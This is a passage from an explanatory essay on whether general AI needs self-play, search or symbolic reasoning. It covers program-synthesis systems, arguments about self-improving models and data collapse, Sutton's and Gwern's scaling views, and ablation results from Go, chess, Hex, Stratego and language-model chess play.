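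- In the other, it samples made-up programs from the library and trains a neural network to predict, from a task, which operations its solution is likely to contain. The network then guides the next search.

Suppose a ten-step program consists of two five-step routines that earlier tasks also needed. Once both routines are in the library, the program has only two steps. With 42 operations available, there are 42^2 = 1,764 candidates instead of 10^16. Each added routine makes other searches a little larger, so it is worth keeping only if it is useful often enough. Since the system also practises on tasks that it invents, it uses self-play in the broad sense. Its developers applied it to eight domains, but they still had to choose the domains and supply the first operations.

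People may learn rules in a similar way. *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* (Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues, 2024) compared how people and several computer models learned 100 rules, each of which turned one list of numbers into another. The model that best matched people searches among metaprograms, which are programs that build or revise other programs. It can build a rule from an example, so it might record that the list 3, 8 became 8, 3, and then replace the numbers with variables to get a rule for swapping any pair. It also needed far less search than the other models. These results make program-like learning a plausible account of how people acquire rules, but a good match with behaviour doesn't identify the mechanism that produced it. Lake and Baroni's network, for example, matched human behaviour on its own tasks without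 any programs built in.

Knoop and Chollet also made a much stronger claim, that language models could not adapt to even slight novelty, which has not held up well. They gave the example of the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, and which the models of 2024 could decode only for commonly used shifts. Knoop predicted that an outsider, rather than a company training massive models, would solve the ARC-AGI puzzles. Two months later, OpenAI's o3 model scored far higher on them than any earlier system. Whether that result counts for or against program search depends on whether the trial and error in such a model's written reasoning is classified as program search.

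Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a related doubt in 2020 in *Can You Get AGI from a Transformer?* He argued that general intelligence needs a kind of processing that builds models of what might be causing its observations, combines them and searches for a combination that fits. He allowed that a transformer, the network design behind most language models, might imitate this, but doubted that it could do so efficiently. Since then, language models have begun to reason in writing. A transformer does a limited amount of computing for each token, but a model that reasons this way can write thousands of tokens on one problem, proposing and rejecting explanations as it goes.

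### Zenil's argument about self-improvement

A newer argument concerns machines that improve themselves. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, contends that language models cannot keep doing so without "symbolic model synthesis", by which he means constructing explicit models of how data arise. He starts with a model that trains on its own output. Let P be the probability distribution of real data and Q_t the distribution that the model produces in generation t. The next generation trains on the mixture

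P′_t = α_t P + (1 − α_t) Q_t

where α_t is the share of the training signal that comes from outside the model. As α_t approaches zero, each generation learns only to imitate the one before.

Imitation loses information because each generation learns from a finite sample. Suppose one in every thousand words that a model writes is "tungsten", and the next model learns from 1,000 of those words, drawn at random. The probability that the sample contains no "tungsten" is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. A model that matches such a sample exactly will never write the word, and neither will its successors. Over many generations, rare items vanish and errors accumulate. A steady supply of outside data prevents this. If α, the share of outside data in each model's training mixture, stays at 10% and each model fits its mixture perfectly, 0.9^t of the original error remains after t generations. After 22 generations,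 less than a tenth remains.

Even a shrinking share can be enough in this idealised case. If α is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, the error left after n rounds is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1)

which still falls towards zero. With samples of a fixed size, random errors spoil this result, so the collapse depends on how much data each generation sees as well as on where the data come from.

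A more important assumption is that a system improves itself by imitating its own output. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a check independent of the model determines whether an answer is correct. Zenil exempts such systems from his argument, along with self-play in formal games, proof checkers and models that learn from experiments. He argues that the usual predictions of runaway self-improvement involve increasing autonomy, and therefore an outside signal that shrinks toward zero. But a machine can need less human help while collecting more evidence. Zenil acknowledges that a highly autonomous system could keep seeking external evidence and design better experiments as it improves.

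His own experiments suggest that outside evidence matters more than symbols do. In one, a program tried to identify hidden rules that generated strings of 0s and 1s, starting from eight known digits and an explicit list of candidate rules. When it treated its own predictions as new evidence, it was 54% accurate on later digits after 14 rounds, barely better than guessing. When it received one true digit each round, it reached 99% with digits chosen at random and 100% when it selected the most informative ones. The program had symbolic rules in every case, so the failure came from a lack of evidence.

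Another experiment compared rule search with a small transformer at predicting 64 digits after seeing 16. The transformer got 54% right, while an average over all the candidate rules that fitted the first 16 digits got 75%. Giving more weight to shorter programs, as the theory behind Zenil's proposal recommends, reduced the search's score to 65%. The search could choose from 11,250 rules, including the correct one, whereas the transformer had only the 16 digits to learn from, so the comparison mostly shows how valuable it is to know the right family of rules in advance. Zenil does not present the transformer as a stand-in for a large language model.

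Zenil also tested 26 language models as predictors of simple digit sequences. He compared them with a standard statistical method that ignores how simple a rule is. A predictor that averages over many programs and gives this method a weight of 10% can never fall more than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits behind it. Over 24 digits, every language model exceeded this limit on its hardest sequence, falling between 4.5 and 128 bits behind. This is evidence that such models do not already approximate ideal program-based prediction, though Zenil notes that it does not limit what they could do as part of a larger system.

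His conclusion also does not require a built-in symbolic component. He defines symbolic model synthesis by what it does, so a transformer would qualify if it learned to build runnable models, test them against independent evidence and revise them when they failed. A language model that writes a program, runs it on new data and corrects it after an error already does much of this.

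## The reply from scale and search

Supporters of scaling can accept much of both arguments, including that a general intelligence must sometimes go beyond what people have written and sometimes reason exactly. But they think a large enough network can do both without self-play or explicit symbols, though these may be useful. They argue that to predict text very well, a network has to acquire the skills that produced it, including reasoning by rules. It can then pick up unfamiliar tasks from a few examples and, with time to write out its reasoning, search for answers that nobody has given before. In their view, all of this improves with more computing power, while components designed for one kind of thinking eventually hold a system back.

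### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton (2019) makes the historical part of this argument in *The Bitter Lesson*. He writes that over 70 years, AI researchers kept building their own understanding of a subject into their programs. This helped at first, but progress levelled off, and the breakthrough came from general methods that could use ever cheaper computing power. The program that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

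Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to improve indefinitely as computing power grows. His essay objects to human knowledge that programmers write in, not to self-play, which he counts as a form of learning and credits for the success in Go. He told *Nature*, in an article republished as Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake".

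The history is less one-sided than Sutton's lesson suggests. Sutton himself notes that modern vision networks still use convolution, a human-designed structure that lets a network recognise a pattern anywhere in an image. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that DeepMind's Go programs also started with convolution, the rules of the game and a search procedure. Even if hand-built systems always lose eventually, one of them could reach AGI first. Sutton has since described the lesson as an observation about one period of history that may not hold for the next 70 years.

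### The scaling hypothesis

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the writer Gwern made the bolder claim that sophisticated behaviour will emerge if researchers find a network design that scales and simply train ever larger versions on varied data, because such behaviour is the easiest way to do well on all of it. His main evidence was GPT-3, an OpenAI model 117 times larger than its predecessor. It was trained only to predict text, yet it could translate, unscramble anagrams and do some arithmetic.

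Gwern measures a model's error by the average number of bits needed to record what it failed to predict. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is reduces this to about 5, and learning which words exist reduces it to 3 or 4. People reach roughly 0.7. The last errors are rare, but avoiding them takes understanding. For example, in the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model that knows nothing about gender has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit of error. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, that is 0.014 bits per character, so a tiny improvement in the average can reflect a real advance in what the model knows.

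A network could try to reduce its error by memorising examples, but this soon takes too much storage. There are about 8 billion pairs of five-digit numbers, while the method for adding them needs only a table of 100 single-digit sums and a rule for carrying. Gwern expects networks to rely mostly on memorising early in training and on the general method later, when the data are too varied to store.

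Gwern writes that this argument was never convincing by itself. A perfect predictor would have to be intelligent, but training one might take more text than exists, or the network might use its capacity on trivia. The online essay *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* argues that we cannot infer from success in the limit when a model will get close. GPT-3's results persuaded Gwern that the approach worked in practice. Later progress is harder to credit to prediction alone, because developers have added so much reinforcement learning.

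### Why Sutton doubts language models

People often cite *The Bitter Lesson* as a reason to build bigger language models, but Sutton is unsure that they are an example of it. He told Patel in *Richard Sutton* (2025) that these models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. He argued that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen, and that it has no goal to make one answer better than another. Patel objected that a model trained to solve mathematics problems does have a goal. Sutton agreed about mathematics, which he thinks is more like planning, but said a system has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world from experience.

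The Chinese news report *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026) describes the alternative that Sutton presented in July 2026. In his design, OaK, an agent picks out features of its situation, sets itself the problem of controlling each one, and learns skills that solve these problems. He said that nobody could build it yet and that AGI might take another 5, 10 or 20 years. OaK has no opponent or hand-written rules, but it involves self-play in the broad sense because the agent invents its own tasks. Gwern's hypothesis doesn't require even that, so the two best-known authorities for the reply disagree about self-play.

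### Learning from the prompt

A trained model's parameters stay fixed while people use it, yet it can pick up a task from its prompt. Suppose the prompt reads "lamp → pmal, bird → drib, stone →". The network computes each new token from all the earlier ones, so the two examples affect the numbers passing through it, and it continues with "enots". The same parameters would produce something else without the examples, so the effect lasts only while they are in the prompt.

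Gwern's explanation is that the internet is full of passages that set up a pattern and then continue it, such as vocabulary lists, quizzes and tables. There are too many patterns to learn separately, so a network predicts better if it learns a general method for working out the pattern in each passage. Lake and Baroni designed their training to teach this skill, whereas GPT-3 acquired it from ordinary text.

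Learning from the prompt would make self-play unnecessary only if it worked on subjects people have written little about and let a model build on its own discoveries for months. The model would need no built-in symbols only if it could apply a rule inferred from examples to any content, including strings much longer than those examples.

### Reasoning as search in words

Patel described to Sutton how a model works through a mathematics problem in writing, trying one approach, finding that it is wrong and starting again with another. This is search, with sentences in place of chess moves. For example, a model asked for a number that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5 might try 5, find that it fails the second condition, and move on to 8, which meets both. The network generates and evaluates the candidates, and the text records what it has tried. In a chess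 program, separate code stores the tree of moves and decides where to look next. A language model has to do this itself, and it can lose track of a branch or keep returning to the same ones.

Such a search is limited by the model's judgement, and extra attempts are of little use until that judgement improves. Suppose 1% of the model's attempts at a problem are correct, and it accepts all of these but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts 100 correct answers and 495 wrong ones, so only 17% of the accepted answers are right. If it accepted only 0.1% of the wrong ones, that would rise to 91%.

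Long calculations also require very low error rates. To have a 90% chance of completing 10,000 steps without an error, a model that doesn't catch its mistakes can average only one error in about 95,000 steps. A calculator or proof checker easily meets that standard, which is a good practical reason to give a model one. These tools would become unnecessary only if the model's written reasoning were about as reliable by itself. Even then, that reasoning would consist of words and equations, which are explicit symbols, so only the separate symbolic component would be unnecessary.

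### Data, efficiency and frozen weights

The most pressing objection to scaling in 2023 was that developers would run out of text. In *Will scaling work?*, Patel (2023) wrote a debate in which an imaginary sceptic estimates that a model able to write a scientific paper would need 100,000 times more data than seemed to exist. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of data, so if both grow at the same rate, using 100 times the computing power requires 10 times the text. Patel himself gave a 70% chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would lead to AGI by 2040. But he thought language models would fall far short unless self-play or synthetic data worked, so his case for scaling partly depended on self-play in the broad sense.

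The shortage has not stopped progress. In 2026 Transformer found little hard evidence that scaling would stop working soon. Developers found another source of training signal in problems whose answers a computer can check, though they never found 100,000 times more text. Researchers still dispute whether this training adds new abilities or draws out existing ones. The objection is still a good one against models that only imitate human text, but the leading models no longer do only that.

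Poor sample efficiency, meaning that AI systems need far more examples than a person does, has been harder to overcome. A reporter for *Transformer* learned to drive in little more than 50 hours, while Waymo's self-driving system has covered over 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's real-road driving alone is about 130,000 times as much. The comparison is a little unfair, since the reporter had already spent years learning to see and move, and evolution had prepared the human brain for both.

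Symbols can reduce the number of examples a network needs. The AI researcher Jiayuan Mao told *Nature* that a pure neural network needed 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy on questions about how objects in a scene relate to each other. Her system, in which a network recognises the objects and a symbolic program reasons about them, needed a tenth as many, and with a hundredth as many it reached 92%. This is good evidence that symbols help on such tasks, but needing fewer examples matters for AGI only if its definition includes learning efficiency.

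The third objection is that a model's weights are fixed after training. Sutton argues that no training can anticipate the clients, colleagues and habits that a worker meets in a new job, so a general agent has to keep learning. This is difficult because training a network on something new often damages what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton considers it "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, and his company is working on a solution. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* summarises the view of Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the difference from human learning is an interesting puzzle but probably doesn't matter. Longer prompts and written notes partly make up for fixed weights, but nobody has shown that they can replace years of experience.

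Even if Sutton is right that frozen weights are a limitation, overcoming it requires neither self-play nor symbolic reasoning, because an agent can update its parameters during use without an opponent or explicit rules.

### Whether search is symbolic

Marcus calls tree search a traditional symbolic technique and describes AlphaGo and its successors as hybrids in which a neural network works inside a symbolic framework. The Computer History Museum also lists search among the fundamental methods of symbolic AI. But Sutton told Patel that search and learning were the simple, general methods that had defeated symbolic ones, so AlphaGo serves as evidence for both sides.

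*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how AlphaZero, guided by its network, simulates many continuations from the current position and adds new positions to its search tree as it goes. This search is symbolic because it applies fixed rules to discrete positions and moves, and the same procedure works for chess, Go and shogi. It is also as general as Sutton says, because it contains no human insight into any of those games. Both descriptions of AlphaZero are correct, since Marcus classifies a method by the form of its computation, while Sutton asks whether people supplied the knowledge in it.

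Marcus has since applied the label very widely. In April 2026 Marcus, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, called Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, neurosymbolic, because its leaked source code included a large block of if-then rules with 486 branch points. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, judge neurosymbolic AI "likely necessary" for progress but not sufficient. In a footnote, they leave open whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a dedicated logic solver. At the other extreme is Cyc, a project begun in 1984 that now holds more than 25 million hand-written facts and rules of common sense. Whether AGI needs symbols depends heavily on where the line falls:

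| What counts as symbolic | Example | Does AGI need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Any code that follows explicit rules | The if-then rules in Claude Code | Almost certainly, but so does nearly all software |
| A rule-following component that the network relies on while running | Tree search, a Python interpreter | Open, and researchers can test it by removing the component |
| Human knowledge written out as rules | Cyc | Probably not, since language models learn much of this from text |

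The middle version is the one worth arguing about. The if-then rules in Claude Code are not evidence for it, and Cyc's failure to produce AGI is not enough to refute it.

### What a general agent must learn

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve many multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. "World model" has several meanings (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026), but in this proof it means an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

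The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent. Every state must be reachable from every other, and the probabilities must not change over time. The agent receives goals with up to n steps, and for each goal its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can observe which actions it chooses for different goals can then estimate every P with an error of at most

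√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.105 when n is 51 and 0.0105 when n is 5,001. An agent that can handle much longer goals must therefore have a much more accurate model.

The proof works by offering the agent choices. For example, a lever might turn on a green light with unknown probability. The agent pulls it 100 times and can succeed either by seeing green at most 40 times or by seeing it more than 40 times, but it must first make a different move depending on which option it chooses. A capable agent chooses the likelier option, so its first move shows whether the probability is below or above roughly 40%. Repeating the test with other numbers narrows the estimate.

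Agents that pursue only immediate goals are an exception. To get green on the next pull, an agent needs to know which lever is best but not how good it is, and Richens and colleagues proved that nothing useful about the probabilities can be recovered from such an agent. In a test on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, their method recovered an accurate model on average, even though the agents failed completely at some goals and so violated the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that cannot see everything, act partly at random or are less general.

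None of this shows that AGI needs self-play or symbols. The theorem holds for any training method and architecture, so the agent could have learned its model from self-play, recorded experience or text, and the model could be spread across millions of parameters with no explicit symbols. Even a giant lookup table that listed a good action for every goal and history would contain a world model in this sense. Richens and colleagues note that they proved the information is present in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent plans with it.

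Belle and Marcus think neurosymbolic AI is probably necessary, mainly because reliable answers about the world require world models, which neurosymbolic AI can provide. The theorem supports the claim that world models are required, at least for agents with goals that take many steps. But the argument also assumes that ordinary networks cannot learn good enough world models, and the theorem gives no reason to believe that, because it applies to every architecture.

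## Board games: removing self-play, search or human knowledge

Board games are the easiest place to test whether an ingredient is necessary, because researchers can remove it from a program, play the reduced version against the original and count the wins. Before anyone ran such a test on self-play, IBM's Deep Blue showed that a machine can beat the best humans at a hard game without it. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997 using a massive search and a hand-written method of scoring positions.

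In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon learned backgammon by playing against itself and became nearly as good as the best human players. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, notes that many years passed before AlphaGo took self-play to world-champion level in a highly complex game. Like Marcus, the textbook treats AlphaGo as partly symbolic, so switching off its tree search also tests whether the program needs symbols.

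### The AlphaGo Zero training loop

For the first versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind trained a policy network to predict human experts' moves, then improved it by reinforcement learning. A value network learned to predict the winner when the policy network played itself, and a tree search used both networks. One version beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in 2015, and another beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in 2016.

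For AlphaGo Zero, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, removed the human games. A single network, which starts with random parameters, outputs both the move probabilities and the value. Training then repeats a cycle:

1. The program runs 1,600 simulations from the current position. Each one follows the search tree down to a new position, which the network evaluates.
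2. The program picks a move according to how often the simulations tried each one. It does the same for the other side, and so on until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices, and its value comes closer to the actual result.
4. The improved network guides the search in the next round of games.

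Within a simulation, the program follows the move with the highest sum of the average value of the positions it has already found beyond that move and a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N). Here P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits. For a move with P = 0.6 and nine visits, P/(1 + N) is 0.6/10 = 0.06, while for an unvisited move with P = 0.2 it is 0.2. The search therefore starts with the moves to which the network gives the highest probability but soon tries others.

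Let p be the network's move probabilities, π the search's, v the network's value and z the result, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training reduces

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large parameters. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player won, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the search's.

Suppose the network assigns two moves probabilities of 70% and 30%, but the search finds a strong reply to the first move and spends only 400 of its 1,600 simulations on that move. The network then learns to predict each move's share of the simulations, 25% and 75%. After that, the next search can concentrate on the second move and look further ahead. The cycle repeats, with each new search improving on the network's latest predictions.

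In this cycle, self-play gives the program positions, an equally strong opponent and game results, while search gives it better moves to imitate than its own first guesses.

### Self-play against human games

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. This network played better at first, and it stayed better at predicting the moves and winners of professional games. But AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within 24 hours of starting from random play. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0.

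This is strong evidence that imitating people was the worse method for Go, but it is less clear how much of the advantage came from self-play. The human-trained network learned to copy moves people had chosen, whereas AlphaGo Zero's network learned to copy moves chosen by a search that played better than the network alone. Training a third network on positions from human games, but with a search choosing the moves to copy, would have helped to separate the effect of self-play from the effect of search.

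Go programs can reach superhuman play with or without learning from human games. AlphaGo Master, which used AlphaGo Zero's algorithm but also human data and hand-designed inputs, beat the strongest professionals 60–0 online in January 2017. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained without human games for 40 days on 29 million games of self-play, beat Master 89–11.

For AlphaGo Zero, "without human knowledge" means without human knowledge of Go. People still designed its network, and the design mattered a lot. When Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same recorded self-play games, a newer type of layer added over 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks added about 600 more. Marcus's objection that such programs start with a good deal of built-in structure therefore holds for AlphaGo Zero.

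### Switching off the search in Go

With five seconds of thinking time per move, the full AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185. Its network alone, always playing the move with the highest probability, had a rating of 3,055. The gap is 2,130 points, so the network's expected score against the full program is

1/(1 + 10^(2130/400)) ≈ 0.0000047

or about one point in 211,000 games. Nobody has played that many. The figure extrapolates from a tournament that included programs of intermediate strength, and such a large gap should not be taken literally. The formula works well for smaller gaps. AlphaGo Zero's lead of 327 points over Master predicts 87 points from 100 games, and it scored 89.

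The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was rated 3,144, only 89 points above the network without search, which would be expected to win about 37 of 100 games against it. Against the version that beat Lee Sedol, rated 3,739, the network would be expected to win about 2 of 100. The network without search was therefore very strong, perhaps of professional standard, but not superhuman.

The test also removed search only from play. Every move that the network had learned to prefer came from a search during training.

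### Removing game-specific tuning, then the rules

AlphaGo Zero used some facts about Go beyond the rules, such as that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change who is winning. This isn't true in chess, where pawns move only forwards. AlphaZero didn't use such facts, and *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that one algorithm, given only the rules, learned both chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Against the shogi program Elmo, it won 90, drew 2 and lost 8.

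AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. A good network can evidently make up for much less search, though AlphaZero still searched a lot.

AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of a game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a program that replaced the rules in all three roles with a trained network. One part of the network turns the current position into a list of numbers. Another takes those numbers and a possible move and produces new numbers to represent what happens next. A third uses the numbers to predict the best move and the winner. The numbers only have to lead to good predictions and need not describe a board.

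MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It still received some information about the rules from the game, namely the legal moves in the actual position and the final result, but it built its search tree without any supplied rules. This is some evidence against the view that reasoning needs explicit, human-written rules, though the tree, with its discrete moves and visit counts, was still symbolic in Marcus's sense.

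MuZero also learned 57 Atari video games without playing against itself. On a scale where random play scores 0% and human testers score 100%, its median score was 2,041%. The previous record of 1,921% was set by R2D2, a system that learned by trial and error without tree search.

Search during play helped MuZero much more in Go than in Atari games. In Go, MuZero kept improving as its search time rose to ten seconds, about a hundred times what it had used in training. In the Atari games, extra search helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations, and the network played well without search. Search mattered more during training. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced it with a standard trial-and-error method in Ms. Pac-Man, the system learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score. That test covered a single game, but it shows why researchers have to specify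 whether an ablation removes search from training or from play.

### "Grandmaster-level" chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues built a chess player without self-play or a search tree. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had the chess engine Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. The 15.3 billion estimates, at 50 milliseconds each, would have taken one computer process 8,864 days. A transformer with 270 million parameters then learned to predict these estimates. It plays the legal move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

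The network reached a grandmaster-level Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games against people. Memorisation cannot explain this, since almost every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. The network also solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, nearly as many as AlphaZero with search (95.6%).

But its rating against other programs on Lichess was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower rating. People tend to resign lost positions while programs play on, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable because they rarely play each other, and programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks, and note that online ratings run well above those from ordinary tournaments and that nobody has tested these networks in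 slow games. The online post *Skepticism About DeepMind’s “Grandmaster-Level” Chess Without Search* also questioned the result, but its author accepted the claimed strength after the researchers described further unpublished results.

The player also relied on some search. In won positions, many moves looked equally good, so it sometimes made no progress and could even fail to win. When its five best moves all had a predicted chance of winning above 99%, the researchers checked with Stockfish and used Stockfish's choice among them. The network might also have learned to look ahead internally, so "without search" means only that no separate code builds a search tree.

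The most important qualification is that the training data came from Stockfish, which searches, so the network learned to approximate the results of that search. The data also reflected human knowledge, because Stockfish's own evaluation network had learned from an earlier version that used human chess heuristics. The network did not fully match Stockfish, and Ruoss and colleagues consider a network trained this way unlikely to outperform the program it learned from by much. Their experiment shows that a program can do without self-play and a search tree if a stronger program has already done the searching.

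Their tournament also measured how much search improved programs that had learned by self-play. AlphaZero was rated 2470 with 400 simulations per move and 1992 when its value network chose moves without search. For Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, the ratings were 2858 and 2418. Removing search therefore lowered the two programs' ratings by 478 and 440 points, far less than the 2,130 points AlphaGo Zero lost in Go. The comparison is rough because AlphaGo Zero had more time to search and frequent draws compress chess ratings.

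Better networks have since narrowed the gap. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 191 million parameters to predict the choices made by Leela's search in games against itself, at 600 positions per move. With a single evaluation per move, the new network was rated 2374, compared with 2299 for Ruoss's network on the same scale, and used less than a fiftieth of the computation. Its rating rose to 2466 when it evaluated every legal move. In early experiments, the kind of network that had guided the search in the recorded games hardly mattered, and Monroe and colleagues concluded that the strength of the teacher, the player that produced those games, matters far more.

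Self-play without search has added little to such networks so far. Miłosz and colleagues took one that had learned from searches and trained it further on games against itself, with no tree search in training or play. Its accuracy on puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, while its playing strength stayed the same or improved slightly. Without a term that kept it close to the original network, it collapsed into repeating a single line of play. The extra training lasted only about 2,000 steps, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a much longer run could do.

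The strongest chess programs still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Stockfish was rated 3652 and Leela 3444 on a list for computer programs. Stockfish is a classical search program rather than a self-play one.

### Trading search for training

If search only makes up for an imperfect network, enough training should replace it. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how far training could replace search in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, then varied how many positions they could search per move. On the largest board, ten times as much computing in training replaced about 15 times as much in play. This held until the search was down to a single position, which amounts to no search.

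For example, a model that needed to search 225 positions per move could play equally well by searching one position if it had 100 times the training, since 15² = 225. Jones had expected search to take much less compute than training. His explanation was that a search has to improve the choice in only one position, while training has to improve it in every position.

Strength also rose smoothly with computing. A model with twice its opponent's computing won about two thirds of their games, and no sudden jump suggested that a model had learned some key idea. This slightly supports the reply from scale, since it suggests that search during play is a matter of how much computing is used.

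The extra training needed to replace search can be prohibitive, though. If the Hex rate held for Go, which nobody has shown, replacing a search of 1,600 positions would take about 530 times the training. AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run would take 58 years on the same machines. Doing without search is also easier on a 9 × 9 Hex board, where the best models already matched a program that plays perfectly. All of Jones's models used a 64-position search during training, so his result concerns only search during play.

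### Games with hidden information

Search is harder when players can't see everything. Suppose a poker pot holds 100 chips and you bet another 100. Your opponent must call 100 to win 200, so calling is profitable if you are bluffing more than a third of the time. The value of your bet depends on how often you would make it with other cards, so a search that considers only the cards you hold will misjudge that value.

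Programs can still search in poker. Schrittwieser and colleagues list it with chess and Go among the games in which programs using look-ahead search have beaten champions. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), one such program, Libratus, outplayed champions at two-player poker in 2017, partly by making very large bets that top players were not using at the time. Measuring how much of a program's strength comes from search requires games against the same program with search switched off, because a win against people doesn't isolate the effect of search.

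Stratego hides much more, because each player arranges 40 pieces whose identities the opponent cannot see. DeepMind (2022) thought ordinary tree search could not handle the number of possibilities. Its program DeepNash used no search and learned from self-play alone, with a method that moves towards equilibrium play. It ranked in the all-time top three among human experts on Gravon, the largest online Stratego site. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) quotes Vincent de Boer, a former world champion, as saying he had never before seen a program come close to beating an experienced player.

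Three years later, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, exceeded human level by adding search during play to a program trained by self-play. This shows that search is possible in Stratego after all, and useful. But different teams built DeepNash and the newer program using different training methods, so comparing the two doesn't measure how much search contributes.

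*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, June 2026) describes the clearest case of superhuman play without search. A transformer learned Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players see only part of the map, from wins and losses against itself over seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18, and ranked first in all ten weekly standings over two months. Straka and Schmid's account of the project, under the same title, adds that they also left out the imitation of human games and the large population of opponents that earlier systems had used. Far fewer people have studied Generals.io than chess or Go, so its best players may be easier to beat. But the game still requires long-term planning, and the program won without built-in look-ahead.

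### Language models at the chessboard

General language models are trained on a great deal of text about chess but have no built-in chess engine, and until recently they played badly. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested a range of models, and only OpenAI's o3 performed better than the average Chess.com user, whose rating is 611.

By October 2026, language models had become much better at chess. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had several models each play 32 full games against chess engines of varying strength. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had an estimated Lichess rating of 2201, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had one of 2071. The median grandmaster is rated 2730 on that scale, so Gemini's expected score in 100 games against such a player would be between four and five points. The tests did not include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, which may well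 be stronger. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) found that frontier models also had room to improve on a wider set of board games.

These ratings are hard to compare across studies. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) reviewed 13 papers on chess language models and found that only five estimated a rating. No two of those five used the same combination of rating system, type of opponent and number of games. The improvement since 2025 is too large to result from these differences alone, but its exact size is uncertain.

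Language models benefit from search as game programs do. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on board games and added search, either with separate code or within the model's own output. Both methods raised its win rate, and the model reached grandmaster level in chess while considering about as many moves per decision as a human grandmaster.

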